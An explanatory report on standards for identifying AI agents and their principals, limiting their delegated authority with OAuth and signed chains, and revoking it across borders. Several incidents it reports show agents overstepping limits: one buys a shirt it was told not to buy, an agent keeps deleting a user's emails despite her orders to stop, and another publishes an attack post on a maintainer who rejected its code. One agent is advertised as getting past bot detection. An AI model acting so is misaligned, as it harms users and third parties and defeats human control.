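# Cross-border standards for attributing, authorising and revoking the actions of AI agents

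## What it means for an AI action to be attributable, authorised and revocable

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out actions for someone without approval of each step. Agents order goods, move money, send messages and change records, often on systems that belong to other people. Whoever receives an agent's request must decide whether to accept it. A seller, for example, wants to know whose order it is, whether the agent had permission to place it, and whether that permission still holds. The same questions arise when an order goes wrong and the parties dispute who should pay.

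Definitions of an agent differ in how much they cover. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes systems that decide and act "with limited human supervision". *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes drones, robots and the copies that an agent makes of itself. Older programs also run unattended, but they follow fixed rules. A conventional program receives clicks and form entries, while an agent may have to work out what it is allowed to do from a spoken sentence, a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards.

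An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its operator is whoever runs it. A company that runs its own agent is both. When someone subscribes to a shopping assistant, the subscriber is the principal and the firm that runs the assistant is the operator. The relying party is whoever receives the agent's request and must decide whether to honour it, such as a shop, a bank or a public registry. Agents can pass work to other agents, which may have different operators. A delegation chain is the sequence of grants of authority from the principal, through one or more agents, to the agent that finally acts.

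### Signatures, credentials and tokens

A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a short code, the signature. Anyone who has the public key can check that the matching private key produced the code and that nobody has changed the message since. The check does not show that the rightful owner used the key, or that the message is true.

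A credential is a digitally signed statement about an agent, a person or an organisation that others can check, such as a company's statement that a certain agent acts for it. Technical usage is often looser. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the broad sense of any data that a system accepts as evidence of identity or authority, which includes passwords. But a password proves something only to a service where it is already registered, so it is of little use between strangers. Anyone who checks a signed credential must also start from a public key or an issuer that they accept without further proof, called a trust anchor.

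A token is a credential, usually short-lived, that an agent uses to access a service. Many websites issue tokens through OAuth, a protocol that lets users give an application access to their accounts without sharing their passwords. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it. API keys, the secret strings that programs use to access an online service, have the same weakness. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that API keys also tend to give access to everything the service offers.

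### The three properties, and how each can fail alone

An action is attributable if evidence that others can check ties it to a particular person or organisation. It is authorised if the agent held a permission that covered it when it acted. It is commonly called revocable if the person who gave the permission can withdraw it before it expires and the withdrawal reaches those who rely on the permission. Strictly, only the permission is revocable, because withdrawing it stops later actions but does not undo earlier ones, such as dispatching a parcel.

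The research literature makes similar distinctions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom; delegation, which limits what the agent receives; and the tracking of withdrawn grants. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the use of agents with customer accounts, includes all three in its definition of a delegated permission. Its reasons are that the agent must not replace the account holder as the party to the contract, that it may do only what the account holder could do and has allowed, and that a grant the holder cannot withdraw begins to look like a transfer of the account.

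Suppose a company lets an agent book travel for up to 2,000 euros, and the agent books a 3,000-euro flight in the company's name. Everyone knows whose agent made the booking, but it had no permission to spend that much. Fortune gives a subtler example, in which a user tells an agent, "Find me a shirt for less than $30, but do not buy it", and the agent buys one. The retailer's records show an order through the user's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show a charge. All of these records may be accurate. The purchase went through because the user had approved general access weeks earlier, so the agent still held a valid token for the checkout. The instruction not to buy never left the agent provider's systems. Whether the purchase was authorised therefore depends on whether one looks at the old general grant or the new narrow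 one, and the retailer could see only the old one.

Overspending can also go unnoticed for months even when the account holder is known. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reported that Amazon overspent by $1.8 million on an internal coding project that used Anthropic's model Claude, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. The parallel with purchases by an agent is loose, because the money went on the AI service itself.

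An action can be authorised but not attributable when a permitted agent works through a shared password. For example, an employee gives an agent her login and asks it to update a supplier's bank details, which both are allowed to do. The system records that she made the change. If the new account number is wrong, the log doesn't show whether she or the agent entered it, and if three colleagues use the same login, it doesn't show whose agent it was either. NIST says such gaps are particularly damaging in financial transactions and health records, where the parties need proof that prevents anyone from later denying an action.

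According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. As a remedy, South recommends replacing impersonation, in which the agent passes for the user, with delegation, in which the agent presents a token that names both the user and itself.

A well-known case from February 2026 involved an agent that its own user could not stop. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting messages and continued despite her repeated orders to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2026), and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. Accounts of the damage differ. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted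 by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent tried to delete them.

According to Yue, the agent had lost her instruction to ask first when its software condensed the earlier part of their conversation to save space, so the deletions were outside its instructions as well as out of her control. But nobody doubted whose agent it was, and she had given it access to the mailbox. Her orders failed to stop it because they were messages to the agent, which work only if the agent heeds them. The kind of revocation that matters for a standard takes effect at the relying party, in this case the mail service, which refuses the next request whatever the agent is trying to do. Ending the program on its host machine also works for those who can reach the machine, but a company cannot quickly get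 to one in a data centre on another continent.

### Technical authorisation and legal authority

So far, "permission" has meant authorisation, the technical permission to perform an action on a system. Authority, by contrast, is the legal power to bind another person by acting for them. The two often go together, and they are easy to confuse because the words are related.

An agent can have technical authorisation without legal authority, or the reverse. Suppose a trainee in a purchasing department sets up an agent and connects it to a supplier's ordering system with a valid token. Every technical check succeeds, but the trainee may have had no power to commit the company to a contract, and so none to pass on to the agent. In another case, a managing director with full powers signs a mandate for an agent whose token has expired. The supplier's system rejects the agent, although the agent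 could legally have placed the order for the company. A principal may also be bound without having granted any authority, if its own conduct led the other party to believe that the authority existed. Lawyers call this apparent authority.

Blycha and colleagues argue that existing protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who bears legal responsibility for it, under what legal authority it acted, or whether anyone validly granted that authority. They call this the "legal attribution gap", and it includes both who owes compensation for the damage an agent does and who owns what it produces. They propose an architecture in which a registry ties each agent to an identified legal person. Readers may doubt whether economies need quite that, but technical protocols still cannot settle questions of legal authority. For example, a data format cannot determine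 whether a trainee may bind a company, because that depends on company law and the company's own rules.

Attributing an action involves showing where it came from, which is a matter of evidence, and treating it as a particular person's act, which is a matter of law. The legal question was central to a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon for its users. A lower court had barred the agent from buying on the site. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lifted the ban because Amazon was unlikely to succeed with its claim that Perplexity's tool "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws, as Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reported. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, on the court's reasoning, the user, not the agent's provider, accesses the site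 through the agent. Better logs would not have settled whose act the access was. The ruling concerns a preliminary order and one kind of statute.

### Standards, statutes, treaties and model laws

The documents on these matters differ in who writes them and whom they bind. A technical standard sets out details such as the format of a token or the steps by which a service checks one, so that products from different makers work together. Engineers and companies usually write it through a standards body. Nobody has to follow it unless a contract or a law requires them to, although a company may have little choice once all its customers use it. Many of the texts in circulation are not yet standards. An Internet-Draft, for example, is a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many of the internet's core protocols, and it expires after six months. Otsuka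 and colleagues found in April 2026 that the security section of one such draft, on agent authentication, still contained only the words "TODO Security".

A statute is a law that a legislature has enacted, and it binds the people and companies within its reach. A European Union regulation has a similar effect in all member states at once. A bill is a proposed statute. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, shows how a statute and a standard can work together. It defines a type of agent that acts for a user in a "limited" and "revocable" manner. The law would create the legal obligation and leave NIST to identify or develop the technical standards for verifying that the user delegated authority.

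A treaty is an agreement between states and binds those that join it. It often affects companies and individuals only after their own state has passed a statute to implement it. Enforcement is also a weakness. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* notes that international law has no central enforcement mechanism. A model law is a template for a statute, drafted by an international body. It binds no one, and each legislature may enact it, change it or ignore it. Model laws can bring national laws closer together without a treaty, but two countries that have adopted the same one may have enacted different versions.

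### What a border adds

Part of the difficulty arises when an agent leaves its own organisation, even if it stays within one country. Inside a company, a single department issues the tokens, sets the rules, keeps the logs and can shut everything off. South judges that existing tools work well under these conditions but may be inadequate once an agent enters another organisation's systems. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the receiving service typically has no prior reason to trust whoever issued the agent's credentials. It also lacks a shared vocabulary with the sender for interpreting the limits in a token, and it cannot check that the delegation chain is genuine. Booth and colleagues exclude agents from untrusted outside sources from NIST's first project, which is a sensible way to start but also suggests that these agents are the harder problem.

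A national border adds legal problems to the technical ones. Parties in different countries may have no common issuer of credentials, no common court to hear a dispute and no common regulator that can demand records from both. The seller's country may not recognise the register used to verify the buyer, and a judgment against a foreign operator is worth little unless a court where the operator has assets will enforce it. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, accepts in the terms of reference of its focus group on the subject that no single authority can establish or enforce trust across jurisdictions.

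Governments also disagree about the purpose of regulation. Otsuka and colleagues compared five jurisdictions and found that the European Union focuses mainly on making sure people know they are dealing with AI, China focuses on labelling AI output and registering services, and Japan relies on voluntary guidelines. An agent could comply with all of these regimes without giving a foreign seller any reason to believe that its principal will pay.

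### A purchase from Singapore

A hypothetical purchase combines these difficulties. A manufacturer in Germany (the principal) uses a purchasing agent run by a provider in the United States (the operator). The agent may order up to 50,000 euros' worth of parts in total until 30 June. It delegates work to three sub-agents run by a second US company, so there are two operators and a delegation chain with at least two links. The relying party is a parts seller in Singapore.

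The seller fetches revocation information periodically, rather than at every order, and relies on it for up to 15 minutes. This limit is its staleness bound, the maximum age at which a relying party may still act on revocation information. The following events happen one morning, before the permission is due to expire, with all times on one clock.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:55 | The seller fetches revocation information. |
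| 10:00 | The manufacturer withdraws the permission. |
| 10:04 | One of the sub-agents orders parts for 38,000 euros from the seller. |
| 10:10 | The information from 09:55 reaches the seller's limit of 15 minutes. |

When the order arrived, the seller's information was nine minutes old and showed no withdrawal.

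## Identifying the agent and the person or company behind it

An identifier on the order that reached the seller in Singapore at 10:04 could refer to the sub-agent that sent it, the second US company that ran the sub-agent, or the German manufacturer that was supposed to pay. It could also refer to the language model the sub-agent runs on, or the specific running copy of the software that sent the order.

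### What an identifier can name

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of identity. A model's identity lies in its trained weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An agent's identity lies in its configuration, such as its standing instructions and the tools it may use. Workload identity identifies a program running on a particular machine at a particular moment, and delegated identity links a permission to the person or organisation that gave it. The same weights can serve many agents, and one agent configuration can run as thousands of workloads at once.

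Existing protocols blur some of these distinctions. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), an Internet-Draft, explains that an agent platform typically registers with OAuth under a single client ID and runs many agents under it. A service that receives their tokens sees only the platform. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that engineers discussed the same confusion between software and its instances at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

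The IETF's working group on workload identity has changed its definition of a workload. Its September 2025 draft, summarised in *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, defined a workload as a running instance of software. The March 2026 version, *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026), defines it as the software itself, which may have several instances.

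| What the identifier names | In the purchase | What the seller can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that the sub-agent runs on | Very little, since many unrelated buyers use the same model |
| Agent software | The second US company's ordering product | Set rules for a product with known faults |
| Running instance | The copy that sent the order at 10:04 | Block or investigate that copy alone |
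| Operator | The second US company | Ask someone to repair or stop the sub-agent |
| Principal | The German manufacturer | Send the invoice |

To accept the order, the seller mainly needs to know the principal, because supplying parts worth 38,000 euros before being paid amounts to a loan. It also needs proof that the manufacturer's permission extends to this sub-agent, which is a question of delegation. The instance and the operator matter once something goes wrong. If one of the three sub-agents has a fault and keeps ordering the same parts, a seller that can tell them apart can block the faulty one and complain to the company that runs it.

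Other sales require less identification. Flanagan points out that a service can establish an agent's authority without learning who granted it, and a shop that takes payment before delivering a download may not need a name.

If the sub-agents borrow the credentials of the agent that started them, the seller may be unable to tell them apart, because every request appears to come from the main agent. The seller might not even learn that a second company was involved in the purchase. Karthik Rampalli described the problem of this credential sharing to the working group in July 2026, according to the IETF's minutes. Another participant replied that OAuth already has features that could prevent it.

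McGuinness proposes that each sub-agent obtain its own identifier and present its own evidence before it receives a token. The token also lists the agent that started the sub-agent, so a compromised agent cannot use sub-agents to hide its involvement. This would suit the seller, but this chain crosses platforms and the draft adds no rules for that. The draft is also one person's proposal and expires in January 2027.

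### How a running instance proves its identity

The most mature method comes from large data centres, where thousands of programs must verify one another's identity without passwords. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for naming these programs and giving them credentials. Software called SPIRE usually issues the credentials.

Suppose the second US company uses both. An administrator first registers a name for the sub-agent and the properties its program must have, such as a particular user account and a particular digital fingerprint of its software package. When the sub-agent starts, it requests a credential from a SPIRE component on the same machine. The component checks the running program against the registered properties. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived credential containing the sub-agent's name and public key. A different program on the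 same machine would fail the check.

The credential can be an X.509 certificate, the format that secure websites also use, in which an issuer signs a statement that a public key belongs to a particular name. In mutual TLS, two programs that connect each send their certificate and prove that they hold the matching private key. This identifies only the two ends of a connection. If the order passes through a gateway on its way to the seller's ordering system, that system receives the gateway's certificate, not the sub-agent's.

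The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) group works on signed tokens that travel with the request. A sub-agent signs each request, along with the time and a number it uses only once. A thief who copies the token cannot use it without the sub-agent's private key.

Companies already run such systems. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production. But South notes that SPIFFE depends on knowing and controlling the machines that programs run on. The seller in Singapore can do neither, so it must trust the second US company's account of what the inspection found. Public online services have also been slow to accept this kind of identity. In August 2026, API Evangelist, a commentator's catalogue of online programming interfaces, listed only thirteen providers that declared support for mutual TLS.

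Security practice can also make it harder for the seller to identify an agent. Salowey and colleagues suggest that a gateway replace an instance's name with the name of the whole service before a request leaves the company, because attackers could use detailed names to learn how the company's systems fit together. That is sensible for the company, but the seller would again be unable to tell the three sub-agents apart.

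At the July meeting, one participant doubted that the term "workload" fits an agent that has only a client ID and a secret. For agents on a user's own computer, McGuinness would let the platform vouch that it opened the session for a logged-in account, but not that the computer is free of tampering.

Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) do not depend on a particular data centre. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the owner creates a DID from a public key, without applying to a central registrar. Anyone can look up the DID and find a document containing the key. A DID on its own proves only that someone controls that key, so the holder adds verifiable credentials, which are signed by others.

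In the purchase, the sub-agent could create a DID and receive a credential from the manufacturer that links the DID to the company. The seller would check the manufacturer's signature, then have the sub-agent sign a random number to check that it holds the key and has not merely copied the credential. This works wherever the sub-agent runs, but the credential helps only if the seller has reason to trust whoever signed it. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid DIDs and copy models at negligible cost, so a thousand DIDs may belong to one fraudster.

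### Copied instances, short lives and changed models

All these methods identify whoever holds a private key, and a key in ordinary storage can be copied. If an operator duplicates an agent together with its key, both copies produce equally valid signatures. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that enforcing an instance's uniqueness requires tying it to hardware, such as a chip that uses a key without ever releasing it. An operator's careless bookkeeping can also make instances indistinguishable. McGuinness warns that an issuer might give one identifier to a whole pool of instances, or reuse an old identifier for a new instance, and that the server issuing the tokens could not detect either.

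Short-lived sub-agents cause a different difficulty because, as Salowey and colleagues note, an instance may exist for a fraction of a second. A company's own systems can issue credentials that quickly, but an outside body that checks documents cannot. *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), predicts that companies will create and withdraw agents' credentials frequently, and warns that this may strain any scheme in which a third party must approve each step. The practical solution is for the outside body to identify the company once and for the company to identify its own agents. The seller then has good evidence of who the company is, but only the company's word about which agent acted.

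An operator can also replace an agent's model without changing the agent's name, key or certificate. SPIFFE can verify which software package is running, but Ramil and colleagues point out that it does not verify which model weights are in use. McGuinness's draft provides a way to state the model's name and requires fresh evidence after a change, but the server that issues tokens cannot tell whether the operator complied. Tokens already issued continue to show the old model until they expire.

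Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposed remedy that puts a digital fingerprint of the model in the agent's DID document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. Ramil and colleagues object that relying on such a fingerprint still means trusting an issuer unless something checks the running model. They would compare the agent's behaviour over time with a recorded profile. This comparison could raise suspicion, but Otsuka and colleagues doubt that behaviour can serve as identification at all, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Uncertainty about the model is a minor problem for the seller, since the manufacturer owes the same amount whichever model placed the order. It matters more to an investigator who wants to know why the agent ordered the wrong parts.

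### Tying a key to a real company

The seller cannot invoice a public key, so it needs evidence that the key belongs to a real organisation. For companies, that evidence can build on the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that points to a public record of the company's registered name and address. Regulators promoted the LEI after struggling during the 2008 financial crisis to work out which firms were behind which trades. Accredited issuers check the details against sources such as company registers, and GLEIF oversees the system.

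An LEI alone doesn't prove who sent a message, because anyone can copy the manufacturer's code from the public database. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a signed credential that connects the LEI to a key the company controls. GLEIF authorises certain issuers, which check the company and its representatives before issuing the vLEI. Further credentials can identify people by their role, such as managing director.

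If the manufacturer had a vLEI, the seller could find the manufacturer's signature on the sub-agent's credential, then trace the manufacturer's vLEI to its issuer and the issuer's credential to GLEIF. GLEIF proposes Agent Mandate Credentials to extend this chain to agents and their permissions. The chain would show that the manufacturer exists and controls the key, but not that it is solvent. A shell company can also obtain an LEI, and private consumers who use shopping agents don't have LEIs.

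The seller checks each signature in the chain with a public key. Another signature can authenticate that key, except for the last one, GLEIF's, which the seller may have downloaded from GLEIF's website or received with its software. If an attacker had substituted a false key at that point, credentials forged with it would pass the check. Websites have the same problem, and browser makers deal with it by shipping a list of certificate issuers they have chosen to trust.

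The WIMSE architecture requires relying parties to obtain another organisation's trust anchors through a secure mechanism, but treats that mechanism as "out of scope". In July 2026 Arndt Schwenkschuster and Yaroslav Rosomakho presented a separate draft to fill this gap, in which organisations would publish the information in a document, much as OAuth servers already do. A relying party that fetches such a document from a website relies on the site's domain name and certificate. This is a reasonable place to start, but it still depends on initial trust in older institutions.

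Some services let any program register itself and receive credentials immediately. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable person. McGuinness expects services to keep lists of well-known agent platforms instead. Such lists would favour large providers, and a manufacturer that ran its own agent might struggle to get onto a list in Singapore. A seller can also reduce how much it needs to trust a new customer, for example by asking for payment in advance.

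### What deployed agents disclose

Few agents on the market at the end of 2025 offered anything close to these methods. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with developers. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent tells users or third parties by default that it is AI. Makers of business platforms generally left disclosure to their customers.

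When a program visits a website, it sends a short text identifying what kind of software it is. Any program can send a false text, so the website also needs a list of the internet addresses the genuine agent uses. Only seven of the 30 agents had both a stable text and a published list of addresses. Six looked like human visitors because they sent text resembling the Chrome browser's from home or local internet addresses. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests, which let websites check them against a public key. That signature identifies OpenAI's product but not the customer who will pay.

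The researchers did not test the agents, so some may disclose more than their documentation mentions. But developers have commercial reasons to keep their agents from being recognised. A website that can recognise agents can block them, and Flanagan observes that an agent which compares prices and buys without seeing an advertisement threatens some business models. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's shopping agent did not identify itself. Perplexity has argued that such assistants "work just like a human assistant". The maker of another agent, Browser Use, advertised the agent's ability to get past bot-detection systems.

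### An agent without a known operator

In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, judged that an AI had written the code and closed the proposal. The account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him for prejudice (Willison 2026, *12th February 2026*). 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported that the post appeared under the name MJ Rathbun and accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping". In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh called it the work of an agent "of unknown ownership".

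The operator later came forward but remained anonymous. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the agent ran on OpenClaw, had its own accounts and switched between models from several providers. Shambaugh concluded that "no one company had the full picture" of what the agent was doing. According to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator described supervising the agent very little, then deleted the machine it ran on. The AI Incident Database lists the deployer as unknown.

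The account had a stable name throughout, and anyone could connect the code to the blog post. But Shambaugh had no way to reach a responsible person, and he learned what he did only because the operator chose to speak. Outsiders also had little proof that software had acted alone. 404 Media wrote of an "alleged" AI agent and noted that people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

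An identity scheme covers only the agents that use it. An agent that has ordinary accounts, as this one did, remains outside any scheme unless the websites it visits require it to use one.

### The privacy objection

With better identification, services would also learn more about the people whom agents serve. Flanagan gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline learns little of this from a visit to its website alone, but the instructions and limits sent with an agent's request could reveal much more. If several services receive the same identifier, they can also combine what they know. McGuinness acknowledges that his own proposal carries this risk, since anyone who receives an instance's identifier can link all the requests that instance makes during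 its lifetime. He recommends using a new instance for each task or session.

Companies have a similar interest. A parts seller that could follow the manufacturer's agents from one supplier to the next might work out which product the manufacturer was planning, or how urgently it needed the parts.

One reply is to let an agent use a different pseudonym with each service, backed by a credential from an issuer that knows the real name. If the pseudonym stays the same within a service, that service can still recognise a returning customer and block one that has cheated it, but different services cannot combine their records as easily. An agent that changed its pseudonym on every visit would have more privacy, but such blocks would be useless.

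Selective disclosure goes further by limiting what the credential reveals. Otsuka and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An agent could prove that its principal is an adult, or that its spending limit covers the order, without giving a birth date or the exact limit. The method protects only the data in the credential, so a delivery address or payment card can still identify the buyer. The manufacturer in the running example, for instance, has to tell the seller where to send the parts.

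The issuer can also keep the principal's name private until there is a dispute. Car number plates work in a similar way, as passers-by see the number and an authority can look up the owner. The seller would accept a pseudonymous credential, and the issuer would reveal the principal if a court or an agreed arbitrator ordered it to. The issuer would hold a list of names that thieves and governments might want, and a seller in Singapore would depend on an issuer in another country to keep its records and obey the order. Still, if the websites that the matplotlib agent used had required such a credential, Shambaugh could have sought the operator's name even if it had never been published.

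## Giving an AI agent limited authority

The seller may know that the German manufacturer stands behind an order without knowing whether the sub-agent had permission to place it. The manufacturer could give its agent the password to its account with the seller, but *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) lists the problems with sharing a login. The agent's operator has to store the password, and the agent can do anything the account holder can for as long as the password works. The manufacturer can shut out one program only by changing the password, which also shuts out every other program that uses it. A break-in at any of these programs exposes the whole account.

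OAuth replaces the shared password with a token that has its own limits. An October 2026 draft by Hardt and colleagues would replace Hardt's *OAuth 2.0* (2012) and incorporate the security advice published since.

### An OAuth grant, step by step

Suppose the manufacturer has a customer account with the seller, and a buyer in the manufacturer's purchasing department wants the purchasing agent to place orders through that account. Besides the buyer, the agent and the seller's ordering system, OAuth involves an authorisation server, which issues the tokens. In this example, the seller runs that server.

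1. The agent directs the buyer to the authorisation server with a request for permission to place orders.
2. The buyer logs in there and approves the request.
3. The authorisation server gives the agent a temporary code that represents the approval.
4. The agent sends the code back and proves its own identity.
5. The authorisation server checks both and issues an access token.
6. The agent sends its order to the ordering system together with the token.
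7. The ordering system checks the token and, if it is valid, accepts the order.

A token can let the agent do less than the buyer could, for example place orders but not change the delivery address. This limit is called the token's scope and is written as a short list of agreed words. Access tokens usually expire quickly, but the authorisation server may give the agent a refresh token that it can use to get new access tokens without asking the buyer again. An agent can therefore work for weeks on one approval, as in Fortune's example of the unwanted shirt.

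### Naming both the principal and the agent

When the purchasing agent passes work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent needs its own token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another. The program sends the authorisation server a subject token, which represents the party it wants to act for. It can also send an actor token, which represents the party that will act.

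A request with only a subject token results in impersonation, because the new token names only the manufacturer. If the request includes both tokens, the server can issue one that names both parties, which is the delegation South recommends.

The seller in Singapore may not have dealt with the manufacturer before, so suppose the manufacturer runs its own authorisation server and the seller has decided to accept its tokens. The sub-agent's token for the 10:04 order might then contain the following.

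| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | The manufacturer's authorisation server | Who issued the token |
| sub | The German manufacturer | For whom the agent acts |
| aud | The seller's ordering system | Where the token is valid |
| scope | order-parts | What the token allows |
| exp | 10:50 | When the token expires |
| act | The sub-agent | Who is acting now |
| act, nested inside the first | The purchasing agent | Who acted before |

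If the sub-agent had used the manufacturer's login, the seller would have seen only the "sub" line.

However, none of the fields contains the 50,000-euro limit. The seller also learns that the purchasing agent was involved, but Jones and colleagues make earlier actors "informational only" and forbid services from basing access decisions on them. A seller that distrusted the first US company would have to ignore its name in the token when deciding on access.

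The authorisation server sets how much each new token allows. The seller sees the token but not what the purchasing agent had permission to do, so it cannot tell whether the server narrowed or widened that permission. This hardly matters inside one company, where the same department runs the server and the services that rely on it, but a foreign seller has to trust that the server set the permission correctly.

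### What a foreign seller needs to check

*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) sets out ten requirements for permissions that cross from one organisation to another. It is an individual's Internet-Draft, dated 31 August 2026, and describes the problem without proposing a mechanism. Reece has a stake in the list, having built an implementation of all ten requirements and, according to the IETF (2026), filed a patent disclosure in July about the section that contains them. The list is still the most complete one for this situation.

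Six of the requirements concern the permission itself. The first is attenuation, the rule that each step of a delegation chain may narrow the permission received but never widen it.

| Requirement | In the purchase | Does token exchange meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable attenuation | The seller can check that no step widened the permission | No, the seller sees only the last token |
| No call back to the issuer | The seller can decide from the token and from data it has already stored | Yes, if the token is signed and self-contained |
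| Proof of possession | The sub-agent proves that it holds the key named in the token, so a thief cannot use a copy | Only if the parties add it, since bearer tokens are allowed |
| Unalterable principal | The seller can check that no agent in the chain replaced the manufacturer's name | No, the seller relies on whoever issued the last token |
| Check of both sets of rights | The order needs to be within the sub-agent's permission and within the manufacturer's own rights | No, each service has to arrange this itself |
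| Human approval of one exact action | A person approves this order and no other | No |

Reece identifies the failures on attenuation and the principal. The other answers follow from the standard, which leaves its users to decide what the tokens contain and how to secure them.

Calling back is banned because it takes time, makes every sale depend on the issuer's server being available, and reveals to the issuer where its agents are shopping. Without the call, the seller relies on revocation information that may be some minutes old.

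Checking both sets of rights guards against a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using its permission on the wrong target. The second US company presumably runs sub-agents for many customers, so a sub-agent with a general permission to place orders might charge the manufacturer's parts to another customer's account. Giving the agent all of its principal's rights would avoid this mix-up, but anyone who took over the agent would then have all those rights too.

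A chain of signed statements could meet several of the requirements. The manufacturer signs a statement that the holder of the purchasing agent's key may order parts for up to 50,000 euros until 30 June. The purchasing agent signs a second statement that passes up to 40,000 euros of this authority to the holder of the sub-agent's key. The sub-agent signs the order. The seller checks each signature against the key named in the statement before it and confirms that each limit is no higher than the last. The manufacturer's name is in the first statement, so changing the name would invalidate the signature. The seller needs the manufacturer's public key in advance but does not have to contact anyone.

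Several groups are working on such chains. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes CAPMAS, a system whose tokens a holder can narrow but not widen. Zhu, Krishnan and Parecki (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, propose adding a verifiable chain to ordinary OAuth tokens. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, addresses a more basic obstacle, that existing specifications don't represent the acting party consistently.

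### Three sub-agents and one budget

A chain can pass every check and still let the agents overspend. Suppose the purchasing agent, whose own limit is 50,000 euros, gives each of its three sub-agents a limit of 40,000 euros. An attenuation check compares each limit only with the one above it, so all three pass. Together the sub-agents can spend 120,000 euros, 70,000 more than the manufacturer allowed, even though every signature is valid and no sub-agent exceeds its own limit. Thirty sub-agents with the same limit could spend 1.2 million euros.

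The check fails because it is applied to each chain separately, while the manufacturer's limit applies to the total across all chains. A seller that receives one order cannot know what the other two sub-agents have bought elsewhere. None of Reece's ten requirements covers totals.

One solution is to divide the budget in advance, for example into 25,000, 15,000 and 10,000 euros. The sub-agents then can't spend more than 50,000 euros in total, and nobody has to keep a running total. But the order for 38,000 euros would have failed even if the rest of the budget was untouched. The seller also sees only one of the three shares, so it has to trust that the purchasing agent divided the money correctly.

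The alternative is to check every order against a shared running total. The total starts at 50,000 euros, the order for 38,000 reduces it to 12,000, and a second order for 20,000 is refused. But if two sub-agents each want to spend 30,000 euros and both check the total before either has spent anything, both see 50,000 and go ahead. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) points out that simultaneous requests can defeat a limit even when people place them. In its design, the system checks the total and reserves the money in a single step that no other request can interrupt, and only then issues a payment credential that works once, for one exact transaction. The design comes from ChainIT, a company describing its own product.

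*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes Bounded Agents, a research system that also tracks budgets and an agent's earlier actions, so it can refuse forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee likewise depends on the system deciding requests one at a time.

A shared total conflicts with Reece's wish to avoid calls during a sale, since someone has to check the total before each order. As a compromise, each sub-agent could hold a 10,000-euro portion of the budget to spend without asking, and would have to request more for a larger order. Only large orders, like the one for 38,000 euros, would then have to wait for an answer.

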